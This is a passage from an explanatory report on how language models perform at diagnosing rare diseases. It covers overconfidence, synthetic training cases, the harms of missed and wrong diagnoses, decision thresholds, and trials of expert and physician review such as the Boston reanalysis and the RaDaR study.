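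Records that are difficult for models are difficult for doctors as well. In the Chengdu study, the admitting doctor's first diagnosis was right, or at least in the right direction, for 59.5% of patients. Doctors tended to score higher on the records where the models were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.565 (1 is perfect). This matters for human review, because a reviewer is most useful when they succeed where the model fails. Doctors did so in some cases, and in others the model was right and the doctor wrong, but doctors and models often succeeded or failed on the same cases.

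### Writing artificial patients to fill the gaps

If a shortage of examples causes some of the errors, adding examples should reduce them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested this while building RaDaR, the model they trained on both real and synthetic cases. They generated up to 30 artificial patients for each disease as follows:

1. A program draws findings from the disease's Orphanet profile, choosing common findings more often than unusual ones.
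2. It makes the list less tidy by replacing a few findings with vaguer terms, adding some from similar diseases and, if the list is long, sometimes dropping up to half of it.
3. GPT-4o turns the list into a case description without knowing the disease, which discourages it from writing a textbook example.
4. GPT-4o then learns the name of the disease and corrects anything implausible.

The researchers trained versions of a smaller model on different mixtures of real and synthetic cases, then tested them on published reports of real patients. Adding synthetic cases to the real ones helped most on diseases with no real training cases, where accuracy rose by 7.31 percentage points. A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.08% overall, slightly above the 37.58% of one trained only on real cases. Training on synthetic cases therefore helped the models diagnose real patients.

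Adding synthetic cases kept improving accuracy, but with diminishing returns. On the published cases, each doubling of the number of synthetic cases raised accuracy by about 6% of its previous value, so a model at 30% would reach roughly 32%. The trend on hospital patients was weaker and less certain. The researchers stopped at 30 cases per disease because they lacked the computing power for more.

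Researchers cannot write synthetic cases for a disease if nobody has compiled a profile of it. Real cases in the training data covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million. Synthetic cases raised that to 32.84%, which left about two-thirds of these diseases with no training cases. Across all rare diseases, nearly 2,000 were missing because they had no documented profile. Training improved the model's accuracy somewhat on diseases without synthetic cases, perhaps because the model had become better at reasoning about rare diseases in general, but its accuracy on them remained lower.

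Programs that match findings to disease profiles have the same problem, but with a stricter limit, because they can't suggest a disease that has no profile. In one German collection, Jiang and colleagues' program diagnosed none of 27 ultra-rare cases correctly. It could not have diagnosed three of them, because the disease had no recorded findings.

### A limit that better confidence cannot lift

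Jiang and colleagues use a simple count to show that a policy of accepting a model's first suggestion when the model is confident, and sending the other cases to a specialist, can fail no matter how good the confidence scores are.

A model that correctly diagnoses 4.6% of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases gets 46 right. If it answers only 10% of cases, or 100 patients, then at best those 100 include all 46 correct answers and the other 54 are wrong. Its accuracy on the cases it answers therefore cannot exceed 46%.

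In general, suppose a model is right on a share *p* of *N* cases and answers a share *c* of them. It has *pN* correct answers and gives *cN* answers, so its accuracy on the answered cases cannot exceed:

*pN* / *cN* = *p* / *c*

The limit is 100% whenever *p* is larger than *c*. To be right at least half the time while answering 10% of cases, a model needs a *p* of at least 5%. None of the eight small models reached 5% on ultra-rare diseases, so improving their confidence scores could not have brought them to the target. Even with perfect confidence scores, Llama-3.1-8B, the best of them, could have answered at most 9.2% of cases at 50% accuracy.

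The limit is less severe if a specialist reads the whole list, because a case then counts as correct if the right disease is in the top five. By that measure, the limit rules out four of the eight small models instead of all of them. It does not restrict DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is right in 18.6% of cases, more than enough to fill a tenth of them with correct answers. This does not show whether the model can identify which of its answers are correct.

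### Confident and wrong

The small models' confidence was far too high, and in some models it barely differed between right and wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the gap was 0.42 on the more common rare diseases and 0.73 on the ultra-rare ones. Since the model correctly diagnosed fewer than one in 20 ultra-rare cases, its average stated confidence on them must have been near 80%.

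The measure of the second fault was how often a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. On ultra-rare diseases, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 57% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B 90%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B ranked its answers well, even though it stated far too much confidence in nearly all of them. But the counting limit held its accuracy to 43% on the most confident tenth of its answers.

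Stated confidence could not isolate the tenth of cases where Qwen2.5-VL-32B was most confident, because the small models used only five to 14 different confidence values and many cases tied. At the nearest possible cut-off, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 16% of cases and got 16% of those right. On ultra-rare diseases, its internal word probabilities, which some developers prefer to stated confidence, tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

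The study does not explain why the models were so overconfident. One plausible reason is that a model trained on very little text about the correct disease cannot compare it with a better-documented disease that looks similar. The model would then have no serious alternative to the better-documented disease and would be too confident in that wrong diagnosis.

Running a model several times and checking whether its answers match is not a dependable way to flag errors. In the Chengdu study, the more accurate models generally gave less consistent lists. GPT-4o was the least consistent, with a similarity score of 0.152, meaning two lists of ten would share only two or three diagnoses. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent and also fairly accurate, so consistency alone would be a poor guide to which model to trust.

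DeepSeek-V4 did much better. Jiang and colleagues examined the 10% of ultra-rare cases in which it was most confident. Its first answer was right in 69% to 79% of them, depending on the version and whether reasoning was on, when ties in confidence were resolved in its favour. When ties were broken at random, only one of the three set-ups still met the 50% target. Accuracy also depended on a full description of the patient. When the most informative 30% of findings were removed, only 21.5% of the most confident tenth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers were right. A strong model's confidence can therefore be informative, but it was least dependable on sparse records, where a doctor would most want a warning.

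MoBayes is a better example of a system whose confidence indicates when it is right, because its probabilities come from an explicit calculation. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handling the conversation, it was right in 74% of cases when it had to answer every one. When it answered only if it gave some disease a probability of at least 95%, it answered 58% of cases and was right in 97% of those. But it was choosing among 49 diseases that always included the right one. A program of this kind divides all its probability among the diseases in its table, so it could give the wrong one a very high probability if the patient's disease was not in the table.

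### Better warning signs

Other signals can flag errors better than a model's own confidence. Jiang and colleagues tested the gap between the scores of the first and second diseases on a list. On ultra-rare cases, Exomiser's top score alone did no better than chance at separating its good answers from its bad ones, even after the researchers set aside 228 cases with tied scores. But Exomiser was 29.0% accurate on the tenth of cases with the largest gap, compared with 13.3% overall. The researchers' own program was 81.0% accurate on the tenth of cases selected the same way, although this fell to 12.3% under the stricter correction for shared sources.

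A large gap is an imperfect guide to whether a diagnosis is right, because it shows only that the leading disease fits better than the next one, not that the right disease is on the list. The gap also tends to grow with the number of recorded findings. The program marked none of the 217 patients with only one or two findings as confident cases, though it was nearly as accurate on them as on patients with eight to 11. The gap would therefore seldom help patients at a first visit, when few findings may have been recorded.

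Across all prevalence groups, the program's first answer was wrong for 58 of the 200 patients whose diagnoses it marked as confident. In 15 of those cases, the wrong disease was close enough that the same genetic investigation might find the right one. But in seven of the 15, the program confused a dominant disease with a recessive one, which would give the parents the wrong risk for their next child.

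Agreement between two different tools may be more useful than a model's own confidence. A language model was much more likely to be right when the phenotype-matching program also ranked its answer highly. Agreement was a better guide than confidence for all four small models in which both were measured. Yet the researchers had little success using it to improve diagnoses. Someone who always knew whether to trust DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the program would have been right in 39.2% of ultra-rare cases, but a classifier trained to make that choice reached 25.7%, barely above the program alone.

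Any confidence threshold would also need to be checked on many patients. Jiang and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing 80% accuracy on a tenth of ultra-rare cases would take about 26,600 patients. Even that figure assumes the cases are independent, whereas diagnoses for patients with the same disease tend to be right or wrong together. Until someone collects that many patients, hospitals will have to treat such thresholds as estimates.

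### What larger models, search and DNA data can fix

Larger models mainly reduce errors caused by a lack of knowledge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed ultra-rare diseases about four times as often as the best small model, and its confidence was a better indicator of whether it was right. But it lost most of its advantage when the best clues were missing, and training cannot make a rare disease more likely when the findings favour a common one.

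Search helps with the same shortage, and can also find reports published after training ended. DeepRare outperformed its underlying model even on diseases missing from its bank of past cases. Yang and colleagues take a related approach with RareSeek-R1, which can draw on a curated network linking variants, genes, findings and diseases. However, search can't find what nobody has written about, and the query is only as specific as the description of the patient.

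DNA data can overcome unfavourable starting odds. In the earlier example, the findings left the odds of the rare disease at 1 to 2. If sequencing found a variant 100 times more likely in patients with the rare disease, the odds would become 50 to 1 in its favour. DNA data can also make up for a thin clinical description. Adding it raised DeepRare's first-place accuracy by about 30 percentage points at two Chinese hospitals.

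DNA data is little help in diagnosing diseases without a genetic cause, which about two-thirds of the 113 patients whose visits Chen, Zhou and colleagues followed had. Scans and procedures may be more useful for these patients. Each new imaging or procedure result raised the odds that RaDaR would correct a wrong list of diagnoses by about 15%, while new symptoms, laboratory results and treatments had no clear effect.

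Sequencing can also miss a genetic disease. One of the 113 patients had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and exome sequencing of a blood sample had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR suggested PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum, a group of conditions in which only some of the body's tissues carry a PIK3CA variant. The doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a biopsy of the affected tissue supported the diagnosis several months after RaDaR's suggestion.

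## What a wrong or missed diagnosis costs, and how much checking that justifies

A model's mistake harms a patient only if it affects what doctors do. A missed rare disease may go untreated, a wrong diagnosis may lead to the wrong treatment, and a healthy person told they have a rare disease may get treatment they don't need. The harm can range from an unnecessary blood test to permanent disability, so some suggestions need far more checking than others.

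The main tests of language models on rare diseases report no harm to patients from a model's diagnosis, but this is weak evidence of safety because nearly all of them used past or published cases, where nobody treated the patient on a model's advice. The harms described below come from errors by doctors and laboratories. A model's error could do the same damage if a doctor acted on it.

### When nobody names the disease

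Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, analysed the Rare Barometer survey, which the patient alliance EURORDIS runs. It covered 6,507 people in Europe, either patients with a confirmed rare disease or their close relatives. The average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, but a minority of very long waits pulls that figure up:

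| Patients | Mean delay | Median delay | Waited five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.7 years | 0.8 years | 25% |
| First symptoms at age 10 to 19 | 10.4 years | 5.3 years | 51% |
| First symptoms at 50 or older | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 6% |
| At least one misdiagnosis | 5.6 years | 1.3 years | 30% |
| No misdiagnosis | 2.2 years | 0.2 years | 13% |

Patients took about five months on average to see a doctor, then waited another 4.3 years for a diagnosis. Seventy-three percent reported at least one misdiagnosis, which here includes doctors ignoring the symptoms or blaming them on psychological causes. Of those, 68% said the mistake delayed the right care and 52% said it led to inappropriate care. The mistakes may not explain all of the extra delay, since a longer search also gives doctors more chances to be wrong.

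The survey recruited partly through patient organisations and Facebook, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. It also left out everyone who still had no diagnosis, which would make delays look shorter. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, an Italian study of 7,909 patients, found a shorter mean delay of 3.4 years. But 46% of its patients had waited more than a year, close to the 48% in the survey.

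Some diseases take much longer to diagnose than others. In *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, Batista, Valente and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found average delays of 23 years for hereditary angioedema, which causes dangerous attacks of swelling, and 1.2 years for Gaucher disease.

Delay does the most damage when a treatment exists but can't undo harm already done. In cerebrotendinous xanthomatosis, fatty substances build up in the brain and tendons. Doctors can treat it with a bile acid, but patients treated late may be left with permanent neurological disability. Islam, Hoggard and Hadjivassiliou (2021), in *Cerebrotendinous Xanthomatosis*, describe four patients in Sheffield who had symptoms from childhood but were diagnosed at a median age of 39. A larger review cited in *Treatment of Inborn Errors by Product Replacement* put the average age at diagnosis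 at 35, after a delay of 16 years.

Metachromatic leukodystrophy leaves much less time. This inherited disease strips the insulation from nerve fibres, and children who develop it early usually lose their abilities quickly and die young. A gene therapy can preserve movement and thinking, but children with the earliest form must receive it before they have any symptoms. Those with the next-earliest form can be treated after mild symptoms appear, but only if they can still walk independently and have an IQ of at least 85.

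In the year after Britain's National Health Service approved Libmeldy, doctors referred 17 patients to the only British centre that provides it. Horgan, Watts and colleagues (2023) report in *A retrospective cohort study of Libmeldy (atidarsagene autotemcel) for MLD* that only four could have it. Ten of the other 13 had the form that starts earliest and already had symptoms. One, a three-year-old, could still walk unsteadily at the consultation but stopped walking within three weeks.

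A model that recognised the symptoms sooner would not have helped those ten children, because it was too late to treat them once any symptom appeared. Horgan and colleagues argue for screening all newborns instead. But doctors tested three of the four treated children because an older sibling had been diagnosed with the disease. A correct diagnosis can therefore save a younger sibling even when it comes too late to treat the patient.

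### When somebody names the wrong rare disease

Amyloidosis is a group of diseases in which abnormal protein collects in the organs. In AL amyloidosis, the protein comes from faulty blood cells, and doctors treat the disease with chemotherapy. In ATTR amyloidosis, the protein is transthyretin, and chemotherapy does not help. Both types can stiffen the heart and damage the nerves. According to *Screening for ATTR amyloidosis in the clinic*, patients with ATTR can mistakenly receive chemotherapy meant for AL, or steroids meant for an immune disease of the nerves.

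Laboratories do confuse the two diseases, though rarely. *Familial (ATTR) amyloidosis misdiagnosed as the primary (AL) variant* cites a British series of 350 patients diagnosed with AL amyloidosis, nearly 10% of whom did not have it. Genetic tests showed that 13 of the 350 (4%) had ATTR. The paper also describes a woman whose biopsy wrongly indicated AL. Her doctors doubted the diagnosis because it didn't fit her background or her other results, and a further test on the sample confirmed ATTR. By then she had returned to Jamaica, and they could not reach her.

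A wrong diagnosis can also mislead relatives. ATTR amyloidosis can run in families, but AL amyloidosis does not, so if doctors mistake ATTR for AL, the patient's children may never learn that they should be tested. Parents can also be misinformed about the risk to future children. Metachromatic leukodystrophy is recessive, so parents with one affected child have a one-in-four chance of another with each pregnancy. If doctors mistook it for a disease that usually arises from a new variant in the child, they might tell the parents that the risk was very small. The parents would then have no reason to test the next baby at birth, and the baby could miss the only period in which the therapy works. The phenotype-matching program that Jiang and colleagues tested sometimes confused dominant and recessive diseases in this way.

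Other wrong names do little harm, such as the look-alike diseases among DeepRare's errors, which a genetic test could correct.

### When there is no rare disease to find

Long QT syndrome, an inherited fault in the heart's electrical rhythm, affects roughly 1 in 2,000 people, which puts it at the upper limit of what counts as rare. It can kill without warning, so doctors have good reason to look for it. But when the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota re-examined 1,841 patients who had arrived with the diagnosis, it found that 290 (16%) were normal.

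The American College of Cardiology's *Phenotypes of Overdiagnosed Long QT Syndrome* (2023) summarises why patients are wrongly diagnosed with the syndrome. Some had simply fainted, some had a relative who had died suddenly, and some had a genetic variant that looked harmful but was not. In other cases, doctors had mismeasured the heart tracing. A language model could easily make the same misdiagnosis, because a note that mentions fainting and a sudden death in the family resembles a textbook description of the syndrome.

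A wrong heart diagnosis can lead to lifelong medication, a ban from competitive sport and an implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. An unnecessary defibrillator can cause infection, needless shocks and anxiety. *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator explantation* reports on patients who had their defibrillators removed after doctors withdrew the diagnosis. None had a cardiac event over an average follow-up of 5.5 years.

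One wrong diagnosis can lead doctors to misdiagnose a patient's relatives. After a teenage boy died suddenly, doctors tested his relatives' genes and thought they had found the cause. More than two dozen relatives then received a diagnosis of long QT syndrome, according to The Scientist's *Genotyping “Surrogates” Misdiagnoses Deadly Heart Condition*. Specialists later found that the boy had died of a heart muscle disease instead. The Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges* reports that none of his relatives carried the genetic defect that caused it.

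### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that ten of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a rare disease that nobody has recognised. A model flags 70% of those ten patients and 2% of everyone else:

| | Rare disease | No rare disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | About 200 | About 207 |
| Not flagged | 3 | About 9,790 | About 9,793 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 3% of the flags are correct (7 of 207), even though the model correctly clears 98% of the patients without a rare disease. These numbers are invented, but by Bayes' rule, most flags will be wrong whenever the disease is much less common than the model's false alarms.

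Finding more of the true cases would barely raise the share of flags that are right. If the model caught all ten, the share would be 4.8%. Halving the false alarms would raise it more, to 6.5%. At the error rates RareLens had in its large screening test, the same clinic would get about eight true flags and 650 false ones, so roughly 1% would be right.

If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of the 207 flags, the work would take about 35 hours, or five hours for each patient found. That could be worthwhile for a treatable disease that would otherwise go unrecognised for years. Few studies measure this workload. Boston Children's Hospital did not measure it when it used a model to reanalyse unsolved cases, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026).

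### How likely a disease must be before a doctor acts

A 3% chance of disease may be enough to justify one action and far too little to justify another. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out where to draw the line in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. Their method uses three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the patient has the disease.
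- *B* is the benefit of acting if the patient has it, after subtracting any side effects.
- *C* is the harm of acting if the patient does not have it.

Acting produces the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit is larger:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the *pC* term across gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so a doctor should act when:

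*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Here is the threshold for three kinds of action, again with invented values, compared with the 3.4% of flags that were right in the example:

| Action | Benefit compared with harm | Threshold | Is a flag enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, safe blood test | 50 times as large | 2.0% | Yes |
| Test with some risk | 10 times as large | 9.1% | No |
| Dangerous treatment | Equal | 50% | No |

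Adding up the results for all 207 patients gives the same answer. If everyone had the blood test, the seven true cases would gain 7 × 50 = 350 units and the other 200 patients would lose 200 units in total, a net gain of 150. If everyone had the dangerous treatment, the true cases would gain seven units in total and the others would lose 200, a net loss of 193.

Doctors already reason this way without the formula. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat on a fairly weak suspicion because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious patch on the lung.

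It can be hard to put numbers on *B* and *C*, especially when the harm is anxiety or the loss of a sporting career. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability *p* and working out how many times larger than the harm the benefit must be to justify acting, which is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For the flagged patients this is 200/7, so the benefit must be at least about 29 times the harm. A doctor can often judge whether it is without calculating either one exactly.

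In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first. They set two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without further tests. Between them, the doctor tests and treats only if the result supports it. Suppose all 207 flagged patients take a test that is positive in 95% of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. About seven patients with the disease and two without it would test positive, so each positive patient would have a 77% chance of having the disease, which is enough to justify even the dangerous treatment in the table.

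### How much review each action needs

When a model flags a possible rare disease, the amount of review needed depends on what will happen next. If the next step is a cheap blood test, a clinician may only need to confirm that the record is accurate and that the patient hasn't already had the test. Before starting chemotherapy for amyloidosis, doctors need separate proof of which protein is in the tissue. Before telling relatives that they may have inherited a disease, doctors should confirm that the patient had it.

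Review can also do harm if the reviewer is too sceptical. Suppose a reviewer dismisses 160 of the 200 false alarms and one of the seven true cases. With the blood test, this avoids 160 units of harm and loses 50 units of benefit, so the review is worthwhile if the staff time it takes is worth less than 110 units. If the reviewer instead dismissed four of the true cases, the clinic would lose 200 units of benefit and would do better to test everyone the model flagged.

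Even the better reviewer would not rule out enough false alarms to justify the dangerous treatment without a confirmatory test. Six true cases and 40 false alarms would remain, so only 13% of the patients still under suspicion would have the disease.

All of this depends on a realistic estimate of the probability. A model's stated confidence is often a poor estimate, so a hospital would do better to count how many of the model's past flags there proved right. Clinicians can also misjudge the probability. Nixon and colleagues cite a study in which 553 practitioners widely overestimated the chance of disease, both before and after a test result. A reviewer who made the same error would approve too many risky actions.

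Developers can also choose a model's cut-off without weighing benefits against harms. *RareLens* used the Youden index, which picks the cut-off where the share of rare cases caught plus the share of other cases cleared is highest. In its test, where about 27% of patients had a rare disease, this cut-off was best if finding a true case was worth about 2.7 times the harm of a false alarm. In a clinic where one patient in 1,000 had such a disease, it would be best only if finding a true case were worth 999 times the harm of a false alarm. The developers do say that hospitals can adjust the cut-off to suit their resources.

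Patients may also weigh the outcomes differently from their doctors. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a term for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease. A patient who minds the treatment twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting it. According to the paper, doctors have seldom used the original method, partly because its thresholds differ so much from the ones they apply in practice.

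### Caution has its own cost

The main objection to careful review is that patients get worse while they wait. RaDaR identified the right disease an average of 1.87 months before doctors suspected it, so a two-month wait for expert review would eliminate that lead. Relying on a doctor's unaided judgement isn't safe either, since doctors working alone missed nearly two-thirds of the rare cases in the RareLens study.

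Some patients also describe doctors as too cautious. In the Rare Barometer survey, 23% said health professionals were reluctant to order a genetic test or didn't know enough to order one. Faye and colleagues found that 90% of those who had the test anyway had a genetic condition. But the survey only included people who turned out to have a rare disease, so it can't show how often doctors were right to be reluctant.

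The threshold can account for delay. If the choice is between acting now and acting after a review, *B* is the harm the wait would cause a patient who has the disease. A two-week wait adds little to the 16-year average delay for cerebrotendinous xanthomatosis, but it could leave a child with metachromatic leukodystrophy unable to walk. The benefit also depends on what a diagnosis makes possible. In the survey, 49% of people said their access to suitable care had improved after diagnosis.

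The objection is therefore strongest for safe tests in fast-moving, treatable diseases. A doctor who suspects metachromatic leukodystrophy can order an enzyme test the same day, without waiting for a specialist to review the model's suggestion. But no doctor should start gene therapy for the disease before laboratory tests have confirmed it, because the treatment puts the child at risk. Doctors must collect the child's stem cells and prepare the body to receive the altered ones. One of the four children whom Horgan and colleagues treated developed sepsis and spent 48 hours in intensive care, which delayed the infusion by two weeks.

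## The view that expert review makes model errors tolerable

Defenders of human review accept that models are often wrong about rare diseases, but argue that hospitals can tolerate the errors as long as experts can test each suggestion before anyone treats the patient. They think that the chance of ending a years-long search for a diagnosis justifies spending some of an expert's time, and possibly a laboratory test, on a wrong suggestion. On this view, a model that ranks the right disease fourth is still useful, provided the list is short and someone can find out which entry is correct.

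The best evidence for this view comes from Boston Children's Hospital, where a model's suggestions led to 18 diagnoses among patients whose earlier specialist reviews had found no answer. A laboratory confirmed each diagnosis before it was counted. A randomized trial of RaDaR also supports the view, because physicians who used the model diagnosed many more cases correctly. But when those physicians were wrong, they were far more often confident in their answer, which matters most for diseases that no test can confirm.

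### Reanalysing unsolved cases in Boston

A DNA sequence that didn't lead to a diagnosis five years ago may lead to one today, because researchers have since linked more genes to diseases. But someone has to re-examine the sequence, which takes time. Alan Beggs, who directs the rare disease research centre at Boston Children's Hospital, estimates in OpenAI's recorded discussion *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that 2,000 of the 5,000 families enrolled at the centre still lack a diagnosis.

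Researchers from the hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reanalysed 376 unsolved cases with o3 Deep Research, a reasoning model that searches the literature and writes a report with references. They published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2026. According to accounts by OpenAI and Beggs, each case went through these steps:

1. The team compiled a file that did not identify the patient. It contained phenotype terms, basic details such as age, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a table of genetic variants. Filtering out common variants had already cut the table from about 500,000 rows to between several thousand and 10,000.
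2. For each variant, the table gave its rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, the quality of the sequencing signal, and its classification in ClinVar, a public database of variants. Most files included data from both parents, which can reveal whether a variant is new in the child.
3. The model wrote an explanation of the most plausible genetic cause, linking the variant to the patient's findings, the pattern of inheritance and published research. It usually suggested between two and six candidates.
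4. At least two members of the team reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They used the ACMG/AMP rules, with which clinical laboratories sort variants into five classes from benign to pathogenic.
5. If a candidate held up, the team arranged any further tests, and a laboratory certified for clinical work under American rules confirmed the finding.
6. The patient's clinical team gave the result to the family. Only then did the researchers count a diagnosis, and only if the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

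One of the early psychosis cases shows why the later steps matter. The variant table listed no large deletion, but it had a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22. The model linked these to the child's heart, immune, developmental and psychiatric problems and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, which would mean DiGeorge syndrome. Poor-quality readings can also occur without a deletion, so the explanation could have been wrong even though it fitted the case. Follow-up genome sequencing confirmed the deletion.

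The yield varied a lot between the four groups of patients:

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Rare neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| **All** | **376** | **18** | **4.8%** |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall yield is 2.9% to 7.5%. For early psychosis, with only 15 cases, it is about 2% to 40%. The low yield for sudden deaths may mean that few of those children had a single-gene disease.

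The team had first refined its method on patients with known diagnoses. The model found the correct gene and variant in two separate runs for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions, and the correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. In 15 patients with long-read sequencing, which reads DNA in longer stretches, it identified the correct gene every time and both disease-causing variants in 12. These scores are probably too high because the researchers used these cases to improve their prompts.

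In an early trial on 20 solved cases, the model seemed to have got one wrong. Catherine Brownstein, the centre's scientific director for gene discovery, says the team then re-examined the case and found that the patient had two genetic conditions, only one of which the experts had recognised. Expert review can therefore also correct the experts' own mistakes, if they are willing to reopen a case they thought they had solved.

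### What the 18 diagnoses cost, and who deserves the credit

Someone outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records the team reviewed did not include them. These seven are good evidence that the method works, since the model and the earlier doctors reached the same answer separately. Counting only the new diagnoses reduces the yield to 11 of 376, or 2.9%.

The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many diagnoses reanalysis without the model would have produced. OpenAI notes that other reanalyses of heavily reviewed cases also report single-digit gains. In several of the Boston cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a much simpler program that rechecked those databases might have found it. A defender can reply that nobody had run such a check for these patients. Kyra, one of the four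 in the neuromuscular group, first showed muscle weakness at nine and received her diagnosis about a week before she turned 28.

The researchers did not measure clinicians' effort, time saved, cost, the work created by false leads, or changes in care. Beggs's figure of two to six candidates per case would mean roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates across 376 cases, or 40 to 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every candidate, each diagnosis would take 14 to 42 hours of expert time, not counting laboratory work.

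That may well be worthwhile. Brownstein says an analyst working by hand can spend several hours on one variant before ruling it out. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that she spent six years of her doctorate on a single family. But a hospital with one part-time geneticist could not easily find even 14 hours per diagnosis, and the real figure could be higher. Spichak writes that the Boston team now plans to measure effort and false positives.

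Reviewers could see the model's confidence score for each answer. On the solved cases, the score averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer, so it was a reasonable guide to which candidates to examine first. The scores could also have made reviewers too ready to accept high-scoring candidates and too quick to dismiss low-scoring ones. Laboratory testing could catch some wrongly accepted candidates but not wrongly dismissed ones, because dismissed candidates are not sent for testing.

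OpenAI supported the study and its staff helped write it, which is a reason for people with less at stake to repeat it. OpenAI's promotional piece *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), published three weeks before the study, credits the hospital's AI work with more than 40 diagnoses. It does not explain how they were confirmed, so the study's 18 is the better figure to rely on.

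### RaDaR's trial with physicians

The Boston reviewers were genetics experts supported by a laboratory. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested a situation closer to ordinary practice, in which a physician with no special training in rare diseases consults a model before deciding. They randomly assigned 84 internal medicine, paediatrics and neurology physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search with RaDaR. The search-only group was not allowed to use any language model.

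Each physician received five real cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers had cut the records off before the diagnosis or any definitive test, such as a genetic result. The physicians first gave an answer from their own knowledge, then tried again with whatever help their group was allowed. Two reviewers marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Seventy-six physicians finished:

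| | Internet search only | Internet search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Accuracy without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

The difference of 21.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.2 to 31.7, so the model almost certainly helped, though by an uncertain amount. Using the model took physicians no more time than searching did. The researchers found no clear sign that the benefit depended on specialty or experience, but the groups were too small to rule this out.

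More physicians seem to have dropped out of the RaDaR group than the other group. If each group began with 42, as planned, the RaDaR group lost six and the other lost two. This difference is unlikely to explain the result. Even if all six had scored zero and the two had scored 100%, the RaDaR group would still have led by 42% to 31%.

The marking was somewhat lenient, since a closely related diagnosis counted as correct, but the same rule applied to both groups. A more important limit is that the cases were written, so the physicians could not examine the patient or order a test. The trial therefore measured how well they chose a diagnosis before a laboratory could check it.

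### More often right, and more often confidently wrong

After each case, the physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the RaDaR group, 65.9% of wrong answers had a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the search-only group. Confidence in correct answers was about the same with or without the model.

Because the RaDaR group made fewer errors, those percentages alone do not show whether it made more confident errors overall. Converting them into numbers of answers shows that it did:

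| Answer | Internet search only (200 answers) | Internet search and RaDaR (180 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 (28.0%) | 89 (49.4%) |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 39 (19.5%) | 60 (33.3%) |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 105 (52.5%) | 31 (17.2%) |

For every 100 answers, the RaDaR group gave about 21 more correct answers and 14 more confidently wrong ones. The share of hesitant wrong answers fell by about two-thirds. Hesitant errors are the safest kind, because a physician who feels unsure is more likely to refer the patient or order another test.

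Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the confident errors lead to. If a hesitant error does no harm because the physician seeks help, using the model is worthwhile on average unless a confident error does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right diagnosis does good (21.4 divided by 13.8). A confident error that leads only to a genetic test would fall well below that threshold, but one that leads straight to chemotherapy might exceed it.

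The trial also measured calibration error, the average gap between a physician's confidence (rescaled to 0 to 1) and the result (0 for wrong, 1 for right). The error was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without. Choosing the middle of the scale for every case would give an error of 0.50, so the RaDaR group's confidence contained very little information about who was right.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues describe the confidence analysis as exploratory, and it does not establish why the physicians were so sure. A fluent explanation may have persuaded some of them. Others may have reached the same wrong answer on their own and taken the model's agreement as confirmation. Trials in which researchers plant errors in a model's advice are a better way to measure how much a wrong suggestion misleads physicians.

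### Other trials on rare and complex cases

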